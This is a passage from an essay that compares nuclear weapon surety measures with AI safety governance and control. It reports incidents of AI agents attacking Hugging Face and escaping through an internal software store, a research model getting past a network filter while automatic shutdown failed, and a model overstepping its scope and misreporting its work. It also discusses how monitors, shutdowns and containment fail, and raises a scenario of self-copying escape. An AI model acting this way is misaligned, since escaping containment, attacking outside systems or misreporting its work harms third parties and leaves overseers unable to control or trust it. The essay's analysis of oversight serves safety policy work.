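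On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed going beyond pauses by single companies by putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. According to the Indian news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

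All of this is encouraging, but evaluators reduce a company's lead much less than a slowdown would. Amodei made the slowdown depend on other people, which is sensible if he thinks a company that slows down alone will lose its place to a less careful one. So we can learn little from the pledges so far about whether anyone would give up a lead for safety.

Trump has made a coordinated slowdown less likely. Kluth quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI wins", and thinks Trump sees no reason to slow down because he believes the United States is narrowly ahead, while Beijing, slightly behind, can't see how to ease off without losing. On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". According to VOA, Trump said at the APEC summit in Shenzhen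 in November that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he also said "we have to be careful".

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have been more willing to talk about AI than to slow its development. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, they agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called such talks an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

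In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He said the two sides were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. American limits on advanced chip sales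 remain in place.

None of this requires either country to slow down, which is probably why they could agree to it. The superpowers made a similar agreement in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. It didn't slow the arms race, but it reduced the risk that one side would mistake the other's accident for an attack. An AI warning channel could be just as useful, but the governments would first have to know about the incident, and in July OpenAI took days to realise that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. There is also no public sign yet of how serious an incident would have to be to trigger a warning, or whether companies would have to report it to their government in time.

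### Sharing safety technology with a rival

Exchanging testing methods goes further than a warning channel, because each side would be helping the other make its technology safer. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied nuclear precedents for this in 2024, including American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and cases where cooperation failed. According to Hatz's summary of Ding's study, two of the main factors were how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other.

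The history of coded locks shows why complexity matters. In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described American use controls in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would introduce its own. Soviet engineers could act on the idea of such a lock without seeing an American warhead. Sharing the details of a lock is riskier, because a good one is part of the weapon's electrical system, and explaining it may reveal how the weapon works.

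Trust allowed closer cooperation with Russia. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, American officials worried more about thieves getting Russian weapons than about Russia using them. Congress paid for safer railcars and storage containers, and scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together on protecting nuclear material. This work required repeated visits to each other's sites, which would have been almost unthinkable ten years earlier.

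China received less help. When it asked about PALs in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it feared giving away too much about American weapon design. American and Chinese laboratories began exchanging methods for guarding nuclear material, but stopped after a 1999 congressional report accused China of stealing American warhead secrets. Both countries had reasons to want Chinese weapons to be secure, but this was not enough to get China help with PALs or to keep the exchanges going.

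Some contact has since resumed in less sensitive areas. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, describes an unofficial dialogue on nuclear security that has met several times since 2018. The latest meeting was in July 2026 at a nuclear security centre in Beijing. Topics included how AI might help test nuclear security against more realistic threats.

Ding's work suggests that whether rivals can share an AI safety measure may depend on its technical details, which also affects proposals for PAL-like locks on AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that the risks and benefits of cooperation depend on the area. Some advice, like McNaughton's speech, gives away very little. For example, an American official could tell a Chinese one in a minute that agents can use a software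 store as a message board. Sharing methods for training a model to behave well is more like revealing how a PAL works inside, since a rival may be able to use them to build a more capable model.

Safety methods are easier to share for AI than for warheads. Much AI safety research is already public, and a Chinese laboratory can test an American method on its own models without giving Americans access to its facilities. But sharing may not always be wise if a small improvement in safety leads both sides to deploy more dangerous systems. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share their results until they have reduced the risk substantially.

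Countries could also make safety part of a trade. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain can hold without an outside enforcer, but when winning is worth a great deal, it works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too large nor too small. Such a trade would be hard to arrange between the United States and China while the United States is restricting chip sales and both governments regard AI as a source of national power.

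The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would reveal more than a public speech but less than a shared lock. The two sides could easily compare how long they test a model and who has to approve its release. Sharing the tests themselves would be harder, because a good test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack may also show a rival which attacks the tester knows how to make.

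## Engineering measures that carry over, and those that do not

A safety measure is worth sharing with a rival only if it works on AI in the first place. Nuclear measures vary a great deal in this respect, because they relied on different facts about warheads. For five of the main ones, the result is roughly this:

| Measure | What it relied on in warheads | What remains for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
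| Coded locks | The lock is inside the weapon, and guards may recover a stolen one in time | Control over logins and perhaps chips, as long as no copy of the weights gets out |
| Two-person approval | The second person can see a wrong move and stop it | A fair check on copying weights, and a weaker one on decisions to train or release |
| Parts that fail harmlessly | Heat disables the weapon without power, software or people | Automatic stops, which can themselves fail |
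| Physical isolation | A stored weapon needs almost nothing from outside | Training without internet access, but much less for models in ordinary use |
| Keeping weapons out of use | An idle weapon still deters | Delayed releases, which cost the developer money and perhaps its lead |

Nuclear surety measures that rely on physics to work without human intervention lose the most effectiveness when applied to AI. Measures that limit who can reach the dangerous system, or how often it is exposed to hazards, still work for AI, but less well.

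### Locks on models and chips

Opening a permissive action link (PAL) takes two different codes, entered at the same time or close together, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website. Computer-security researcher Bellovin (2004) notes that PALs were originally meant to stop America's allies from using the bombs. He quotes a weapons designer who thought that bypassing a PAL should be about as complex as "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end".

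A PAL can be useful even if it only delays a thief. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorized use, and a delay is enough if soldiers recover the weapon before the thief gets through the lock. A thief with a copy of a model's weights is under no such time pressure, and an ordinary weights file has no lock to get through.

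A developer can encrypt the model's weights, which makes a stolen copy useless without the key. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the hardware that holds the key needs protection too. This is one reason for interest in chip locks, which would generally let a chip run only approved work, or disable it unless someone kept renewing its licence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites a history of PALs and a 2025 proposal by Petrie and colleagues for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees".

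Chips are a better place for a lock than files because they are physical objects that few factories can make. But a lock on the chip does not lock the model, so an unencrypted copy of the weights will run on any suitable chip that has no lock, including those already sold. Hatz reports a similar warning from Sastry and colleagues, who favour hardware controls but concede that releasing trained weights could undermine them.

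The closest thing AI has to a PAL today is the control a developer keeps by holding the weights on its own servers. The developer can check who its customers are, refuse some requests, and cut off anyone who misuses the model. Hendrycks and colleagues' *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that people with a legitimate need, such as virologists who study pathogens, could get access to a model's dangerous abilities once verified. A PAL can't distinguish between users in this way because it is either locked or open.

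Nobody expected to unlock a permissive action link (PAL) except in a war, but a company gives customers access to its model all day. If 100,000 researchers apply for special access and the company wrongly approves one in 10,000, ten people get in who shouldn't. Chip locks and logins also keep out only people who lack permission. OpenAI was entitled to run the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so neither would have stopped them.

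### A second person's approval

A company can apply the two-person rule to model weights by having its systems block any export until a second authorised employee approves it. This carries over fairly well, because the threat in both cases is a careless or disloyal insider. The rule is weaker for weights because the second person sees a request on a screen instead of watching a colleague handle a weapon, and may approve the request out of habit. The people who maintain the approval software may also be able to bypass it.

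Tamper detection carries over better than most nuclear measures. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of models that companies use internally, cites the Air Force's instruction on detecting tampering with nuclear weapons. OpenAI recommends a similar measure for its agents, which is to keep their transcripts in storage that nobody can rewrite, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A good log is more informative than a broken seal on a weapon because it shows what someone did as well as that they gained access.

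The danger in approving a training run or a release is usually bad judgement rather than disloyalty. Bu Shuqing describes OpenAI's newest arrangement for training in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, examine the safety argument for a run, and each can veto the run.

That is closer to the two-person rule than OpenAI's older procedure for releases is. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a 2025 comparison, explains that an advisory group evaluates models and reports to the company's leaders and a board committee. Leaders who only receive advice can overrule it, whereas neither person can go ahead alone under the two-person rule.

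Suppose three reviewers each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous run. If their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous run in a thousand gets past all three. But the reviewers read the same documents, so if 5% of dangerous runs have a fault that nobody could find in those documents, at least 5% get through, 50 times as many. Giving each reviewer a veto also brings back the always/never dilemma, because if each one wrongly blocks 10% of safe runs, again independently, the three together block 27% of them.

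### Stopping without anyone acting

A weak link disables a warhead in a fire even if nobody knows about the fire, because the heat that threatens the weapon also triggers the protection. AI has nothing like this, because software doesn't break when it starts doing something dangerous. An automatic stop needs a monitor that detects the danger, a signal that gets through, and a control that works. If any of these fails, the model can keep running.

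On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model got past a network filter, and the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A person acknowledged the alert three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

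OpenAI's new guidelines, published eight days later, would pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. This protects against an employee sleeping through an alert, but in September an employee did acknowledge the alert, so the rule alone wouldn't have helped. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a better rule from August. If an alert suggests a serious breach, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rightly makes stopping the default when staff are unsure, but it still relies on people to carry it out.

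By November, OpenAI had built a control that it says can halt the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order. It works on the servers that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each project having its own off switch. An agent that acts every five seconds can take seven more actions in 35 seconds, compared with 1,800 in two and a half hours. However, 1,200 such agents can still take 8,400 actions in 35 seconds.

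A design closer to a weak link would make a model's permission to run expire every few minutes unless a separate monitor renewed it. If the monitor crashed, the model would stop, whereas with an ordinary alarm it would keep running unmonitored. This would be an improvement when the monitor breaks, but a working monitor might still fail to recognise a dangerous action and renew the permission.

Shutting down an AI system isn't always harmless either. A disabled warhead can lie in the wreckage until someone collects it, but switching off a model that a hospital relies on may hurt patients, and any code that an agent has already planted on another company's computers may keep running.

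### Isolation

A warhead can be stored in a bunker for years, and the metal enclosure around its firing parts has to admit only a few known signals. A model can also be trained without access to the live internet, though this has drawbacks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls this the responsible approach for frontier models, given the current state of alignment research and monitoring. The company now limits what a model may do on its machine, separates the work from the underlying computer, and cuts the entire cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also says the Hugging Face incident showed why it shouldn't rely on such barriers alone.

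OpenAI tests the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to get out. This is probably a harder test than people could devise by hand, but it shows only that the barriers hold against OpenAI's current models. The next ones will be more capable, whereas the fires that Sandia's engineers prepared for didn't get hotter every year.

Isolation is also expensive. Help Net Security reports that the tighter requirements caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research, and that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing it covers. Safety features made warheads heavier, whereas an AI company has to keep paying for these measures as long as its models run, so it always has a reason to look for savings.

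The protection also weakens once the model is in use. When OpenAI's employees start using a model, they can give it access to more of the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, and the company then relies more on alignment and monitoring. A warhead's enclosure stays closed until the weapon is on its way to a target, but an agent needs outside access every day because its users want it to read files, send messages and run programs.

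### Keeping the dangerous item out of use

Ending airborne alert reduced the number of weapons that could be in a plane crash. The Pentagon's safety rules limited exposure in smaller ways. They generally barred crews from using real weapons for training or troubleshooting, and they kept the number of people working on a weapon to a minimum.

AI developers have no good equivalent of a dummy bomb. In August OpenAI held back its largest planned training run and did smaller ones to see how the models behaved. This was sensible, but a smaller model may not misbehave in the ways a larger one does. Some faults also appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees who tried a model built for long tasks ran into failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, added new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored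 limited access.

OpenAI took this as support for releasing models in stages. That is reasonable, because nobody would have found those failures without releasing the model. But the argument works only if early failures are small enough to learn from. Nobody would have proposed putting live hydrogen bombs on a few bombers to learn how the bombs behave in a fire, although bombers did carry live ones for some years, with more or less that effect.

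Holding a model back may also mean less than it seems to. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, collects the details of OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model overstepped its scope and was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. But OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it in later products. Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic respond by holding back its own next top models until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. That seems reasonable, but the exception shows how much such restraint depends on what competitors do.

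### A safety case in place of a number

Walske could tell designers what failure rate to meet, but such a target would not be useful for a frontier model as a whole, because nobody could show that the model met it. Other industries have an alternative called a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

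For a training run, the core of the argument might be:

1. The agents can't reach anything outside the company's systems.
2. If they do, monitoring will detect it within 15 minutes.
3. After that, the run will stop before the agents can do serious harm.

Serious harm would then require the first claim and at least one other to be false. Each claim needs its own evidence, some of which can be numerical. For example, 300 shutdown drills without a failure would support a failure rate below about 1%. The company doesn't need a figure for the total risk, which it couldn't calculate. If someone discovers that a claim is false, the company knows which runs depended on it. On September 20, the monitoring worked, but both the network filter and the automatic shutdown failed.

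OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes that developers be required to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The documents would cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it. Someone outside the training team would look for flaws in the safety argument and write a "dissent report", which the team would have to answer. The company would also need a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a newly found security weakness, might invalidate the argument.

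This is a large improvement on what came before, at least on paper. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning, not use of the finished model by employees or customers. The company also writes the argument, reviews it and decides whether it is good enough. Mowshowitz doubts the plan would be sufficient, but thinks full implementation would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it is.

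Dropping the number also means that "acceptably safe" needs another definition. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with not posing an unacceptable risk, which leaves open how much risk is unacceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that work on AI safety has neglected this question, whereas the nuclear industry worked out what risks it would tolerate. It warns that people who want to win an AI race will fill the gap by accepting whatever risk lets them move fastest.

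OpenAI made a partial attempt to fill this gap on November 30. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants common thresholds of ability and wants developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards before they build anything more powerful. One measure the company suggests is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower figure means better prediction.

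A number like this could determine when a company owes everyone a safety case, but not whether the case is good enough, because it measures ability and not the chance of a disaster. It is also a flawed measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

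### What the argument leaves out

A safety case is only as good as its writers' understanding of the system. The 1958 assurances about sealed-pit weapons, for example, did not account for what happens when an aircraft breaks up with a bomb on board. A safety case for OpenAI's tests in early July would probably have listed the internal software store as a protection, although the agents got out through it.

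Suppose a safety case rests on 20 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true. The chance that all 20 are true is about 82%. That is already worrying, and it doesn't account for dangers nobody thought of, because the 20 claims don't cover them.

People who write safety cases also tend to argue for whatever lets them carry on with their work. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had been flying for 30 years. Trusting a clean nuclear safety record is the same mistake.

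Dissent reports and vetoes should help with that bias, and a written argument gives critics specific claims to challenge, but none of these can make up for knowledge that nobody has. Developers can test a shutdown control or a network barrier much like other equipment, but they can say much less about why a model will behave well if those fail. The strongest safety cases for AI will therefore be about the systems around the model, and they will get weaker as companies give the model more access.

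### Holding AI to the nuclear standard

Gibbons's claim in War on the Rocks that advanced models deserve nuclear-level surety is conditional on their really posing an existential threat.

The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2009) justifies its special precautions by the "potentially unacceptable consequences" of an accident or unauthorized act. The same reason would apply to anything else that could do as much harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so the company is already planning for harm on the scale of a nuclear accident.

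If anything, the claim is too modest. Suppose an accidental nuclear explosion would kill 100,000 people and an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion. The AI catastrophe would be 80,000 times worse, so an event limit of one in a million for the bomb corresponds to one in 80 billion for the AI. Someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance that AI could do this would still set the limit at one in 800 million. So Gibbons only needs to convince people that the threat isn't negligible.

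But no developer could show that it met any of those numbers, and several of the measures behind the nuclear standard don't work on AI. In practice, meeting the standard would have to mean something like requiring approval from someone outside the company for each frontier training run and release, screening everyone with access to the weights, and not publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Agents would also get no access to outside systems until their developer had a convincing argument for what would happen when something went wrong.

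Some of these measures are feasible now. In August, OpenAI kept many workloads involving its Astra models paused until it could move them to more secure systems. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to help test safeguards, partly because much knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is classified. But they think AI changes too quickly for traditional licensing to work easily.

The last requirement is much harder to meet. Applied strictly, it would take most frontier agents out of service, perhaps for years, because nobody yet has an argument good enough to satisfy it. People who accept Gibbons's premise should either accept that consequence or explain why AI deserves a lower standard than a bomb. They could argue that AI's benefits, which are much broader than a warhead's, justify tolerating more ordinary accidents, but those benefits are a poor reason to tolerate a risk of extinction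 that a delay might reduce.

The United States did not apply its own standard strictly either, as the slow spread of ENDS showed. But it did have a written standard, a count of the weapons that fell short, and someone who could order the worst of them off the bombers. Nobody could produce a similar count for frontier models today, because there is no agreed list of the protections a model must have.

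## Organisational lessons that survive

The SRAM-A missile stayed on alert bombers until 1990 mainly for organisational reasons. Sandia had developed the ENDS safety system in 1972, so the obstacle wasn't physics. The military preferred to spend money on new weapons, and its representatives held most of the seats on the groups that reviewed safety.

Organisational causes of failure don't depend much on what an organisation makes. Strong links protect a weapon's detonators, so they have no use in a language model, but a review group made up mostly of the customer's employees is likely to be too lenient whether it is reviewing a missile or a model. Weapons officials also took lessons from other fields. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) traces part of the impetus for a 1988 review of weapon safety to the report on the loss of the space shuttle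 Challenger.

The technology still makes some difference, because new AI models arrive faster than new warheads. A warhead might stay in service for 20 years, so it could still be fixed after a two-year review. A frontier model may have a successor before its reviewers finish. AI reviewers therefore have to work faster or study things that outlast a single model, such as how a company runs its tests.

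### The engineer who wanted the old weapons fixed

Robert Peurifoy (1928–2017) worked at Sandia for 39 years and was the driving force behind many safety improvements, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Tribute to Robert L. Peurifoy*. He became director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year he had concluded that the weapons carried by aircraft were a high safety risk, and he proposed fitting the new ENDS system to four older types of bomb.

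Peurifoy's vice president, Glenn Fowler, agreed. On February 1, 1974, a colleague presented the plan to Sandia's top managers, whose reactions ranged from indifference to opposition. Opponents argued that a refit would suggest Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research. In April, Fowler and Peurifoy briefed a general at the Atomic Energy Commission, who took no action.

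Fowler put the warning in writing on November 15, in a letter recommending that the government retire or refit seven types of weapon and replace four others over the next decade. Until then, he wrote, the government should tell the Secretary of Defense about the risk and keep the weapons on alert only for missions that national security absolutely required. Two senior officials came to Sandia to see its burned circuit boards and reacted angrily. Stevens describes most of the official response as delay, through demands for a detailed study of each weapon.

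By 1990, Sandia had given its burned-board briefing to about 5,000 people, including several civilian heads of the armed services. New weapons got ENDS, starting with a bomb that entered the stockpile in 1977, but many old ones stayed as they were.

The argument for waiting for a replacement had some merit, because refitting an old missile may waste money if a new one will arrive in five years. But if the new missile is repeatedly delayed, officials can make the same reasonable decision every few years and leave a dangerous weapon in service for decades. An AI company that expects to replace its model in a few months could easily reason the same way about a fault in the current one.

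In February 1988 Peurifoy, by then a vice president, invited the Nuclear Weapons Council to Sandia for a briefing and got no reply. A year later, Sandia's president signed a letter about the risk. His staff had drafted it for the Undersecretary of Energy, but he softened the wording and sent it to a less senior official, to stay on good terms with him. Sandia's president got no reply either.

A lucky visit changed things. On April 26, 1989, Senator John Glenn was in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague and stopped at Sandia for a half-day of briefings. After hearing Peurifoy, Glenn asked whether the new Energy Secretary knew about the problem and said he would raise it with him. Gordon Moe, the consultant who had led the 1988 review, then briefed the Secretaries of Energy and Defense. Moe wanted Peurifoy there, but Peurifoy nearly missed the meeting because Sandia's new president wanted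 him at a staff meeting instead.

In spring 1990, members of Congress questioned the directors of the weapons laboratories about the SRAM-A. On May 25, the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon had decided to keep the missile on alert. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took it off the bombers in June, and a joint study finished in July found its safety inadequate. Moe's persistence had apparently annoyed people in the military, who were important clients of his firm. He left and took a master's degree in artificial intelligence.

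Stevens worked closely with Peurifoy and admits that other people might interpret these events differently. The case is also famous partly because Peurifoy turned out to be right. Other engineers have presumably raised false alarms that nobody writes histories about. The case therefore suggests that somebody with the power to act should have to answer a serious warning in writing by a fixed date, but not that managers should obey every warning. A reasoned refusal in 1974 would have served Peurifoy and his colleagues much better than 15 years of studies and unanswered letters.

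### Assessors who don't work for the builder

The weapons programme had a formal way to record dissent. Groups of military and civilian members studied the safety of each weapon system, and their reports had to include the views of any member who disagreed with the majority. From 1960 to 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission's member, the only civilian with a vote, submitted over 90% of these minority opinions.

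In 1970 reviewers worried that a knowledgeable crew member could make a submarine-launched Polaris missile take off by tampering with the metal shields around its launch circuits. After the Navy proposed remedies, the military reviewers dropped their objections, but the civilian member, Dick Shay, did not. He got help from Stevens, who had once cut tubing made of the same alloy at an oil refinery, and from Sandia's metallurgists, and they demonstrated how easily someone could get through the shield. Shay took the matter to Carl Walske, the author of the 1968 limits, and the Navy eventually had to make changes costing millions of dollars.

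A second case involved missiles meant to shoot down other missiles. In 1972 the Army's own safety committee, persuaded by an adviser from Sandia, found that the Army's part of the design did not meet the safety standard. The project office appealed to Walske and showed him a slide with a looser limit than the one in a million he had set. Walske asked whether anyone could support even that figure, and nobody from the Army answered. He then ordered a separate technical assessment. Jack Hickman, a Sandia engineer, found that one electrical fault could burn through a safety switch and launch a Sprint missile. Hickman found it only because Stevens took over a week of his site visits, which gave him time to read the contractors' reports piling up in his office.

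These cases are good evidence that outsiders can find faults that the builder has missed or played down. But having a dissenter in the review group wasn't enough. The civilian member of the group that studied the SRAM-A also wrote a minority opinion saying that it failed the safety standards, and the missile stayed on alert. According to the House Armed Services Committee's 1990 panel, the armed service that would use a weapon always chaired the groups reviewing it and usually employed most of their members, who had their careers to consider.

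The panel wanted separate "Red Teams" to look for flaws in each weapon. Nobody who had helped develop a weapon could be on its Red Team, and a team that couldn't settle a dispute with the designers could take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. The panel also thought that any dispute should require proof that the weapon was safe, rather than proof from critics that it wasn't.

### What the AI assessors of 2026 can compel

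METR and Redwood's investigation of the July attack was only partly independent. OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could examine. The earlier incidents in training were out of scope, and so were OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI also allowed METR to publish only 30 direct quotations from the agents' original reasoning.

OpenAI cooperated within those limits. It first gave the investigators two days on site, then invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and supplied more transcripts. METR reports that, except where the report says so, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. The investigators stand by their findings, but they admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. Their honesty about this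 does not fix the problem, because investigators who need a company's invitation have a reason to avoid offending it.

METR has since called for fuller investigations, The Decoder reports, to determine whether particular training runs had taught a model to misbehave and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. METR could not examine either question in July. Because a full investigation might take weeks or months, METR suggests narrower ones first to establish the basic facts. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blames OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wants outsiders to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. If companies won't grant this voluntarily, the commenter thinks the law should require it for incidents above a certain severity.

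The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would be inside the companies all the time, so they could see how people behave on an ordinary day as well as after a disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants, but it can also order a plant to shut down. Embedded evaluators can see only what the company has agreed to show them, and a company that admitted them voluntarily can generally make them leave, unless a contract prevents it.

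The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for outside auditors, but it isn't legally binding, so nobody can use it to force a company to hire one or to fix what the auditor finds. The embarrassment of openly breaking the accord would deter companies somewhat, but probably not much if they think they are about to lose the race.

Illinois has an audit law that starts in 2028. Unlike the other three arrangements, it doesn't let the companies it covers decline. But the power to require an audit doesn't include the power to stop a release, and Congress could override the law before it takes effect. Much also depends on what auditors examine. Stevens recalls that the nuclear safety studies were also supposed to cover security, but he calls that provision "largely a joke" because the reviewers mostly just noted that there were fences and badges. An AI auditor could similarly confirm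 that a company has a shutdown procedure without watching anyone use it.

### Reporting close calls

Assessors can't learn from an incident if nobody reports it. In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan argued that the nuclear forces learned much less from their close calls than they should have. People who report a near miss may be blamed for it, so they have a reason to keep quiet or play it down. Commanders would rather blame an operator than admit their own procedures are at fault. Secrecy then keeps people elsewhere who run the same risk from learning about the incident.

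Sandia sometimes met resistance when it raised safety concerns. In December 1977 the laboratory objected to the safety rules for a new bomb on the F-4 fighter, which required crews to bypass one of the bomb's safety devices while the aircraft was on alert. Faults in F-4s had already sent stray voltage into bombs several times in four years. Department of Energy officials told Sandia to send its comments through a regional office from then on, and that office had already approved interim rules. In 1989, when Sandia's staff tried to include the SRAM-A missile in the annual safety report to the President, junior officers on the staffs of senior officials in the Departments of Energy and Defense resisted.

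The Federation of American Scientists includes incident reporting among its policy options for AI used in nuclear systems. For AI generally, California has required developers of frontier models since January 2026 to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, usually within 15 days. But most of the law's definition of these incidents concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test, so it may not have qualified. A close call can reveal the same weakness as a disaster, so excluding close calls would be a serious gap if the purpose of reporting is to learn.

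Companies also have reason to worry about reporting, because a public report can show attackers a method, alarm customers and give lawyers material to use against the company. Aviation partly addresses this through a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days will usually avoid a penalty. A similar system for AI could protect an employee who reports a mistake, but it shouldn't protect a company that keeps making the same mistake.

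### Vetting people

In the late 1970s, the military's screening programme removed roughly 5,000 people a year, out of about 120,000, from nuclear weapons work for reasons such as drug abuse. This probably means both that the screening worked well and that thousands of unsuitable people had been working with the weapons until someone noticed.

People who pass screening can still behave badly. In 2014, during an investigation into illegal drugs, the Air Force happened to discover that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing the answers to their monthly proficiency tests. Nearly 100 officers came under suspicion, all in jobs that required screening. The pass mark was 90%, but many officers thought they needed a perfect score to get promoted. Their commanders had given them a strong reason to cheat, and a check on an officer's past won't detect an incentive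 like that.

AI companies could screen everyone who can copy a model's weights or turn off its monitoring. Suppose 3,000 people have that access and three of them are disloyal. If screening catches two of the three and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, the company will have 62 suspects, 60 of them innocent, and will have missed the third disloyal person. Screening is still worth doing, but the company would also need to limit what any one person can do alone.

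Vetting may also conflict with listening to people who report hazards. The military relies on supervisors to notice when someone has become unreliable, and a supervisor may see repeated complaints as a sign of unreliability. If an AI company adopts this kind of screening, someone other than the employee's manager should review any decision to withdraw access.

### When there is no second attempt

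The damage from nuclear accidents was limited, so people could learn from them afterwards. Even if a hydrogen bomb had gone off at Goldsboro, the rest of the country could have grounded the bombers the next day. The main exception would have been an accident that started a war.

The AI incidents so far have been bounded too. Hugging Face locked the agents out, and OpenAI stopped using the model. But if an AI system copied itself to computers that nobody could find, and people never regained control of it, they couldn't apply what they had learned to a second attempt. Nobody knows how likely this is, but it doesn't have to be very likely to undermine learning from accidents. If one serious incident in 20 were like this, the chance of getting through ten incidents without one would be about 60%.

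Weaker systems may try and fail first, which would give people time to prepare. This seems plausible, since abilities tend to improve in steps and a clumsy attempt should be easy to spot. But it depends on someone spotting the attempt in time, and OpenAI took 11 days to spot one in July. It also depends on more capable systems not waiting until they are likely to succeed.

Organisations can also learn without having an accident. Hickman found the fault in the Sprint's circuits on paper, before the Army deployed the missile. Sandia's engineers learned by burning circuit boards on purpose, and AI developers can learn by attacking their own safeguards.

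The nuclear record is not very encouraging about whether organisations learn from accidents, because the Air Force kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air for seven years after Goldsboro. An organisation can learn from a failure that does limited damage, but it may not, and it might not get many more chances with an AI system that could escape permanently.

### Why not learn from aviation instead?

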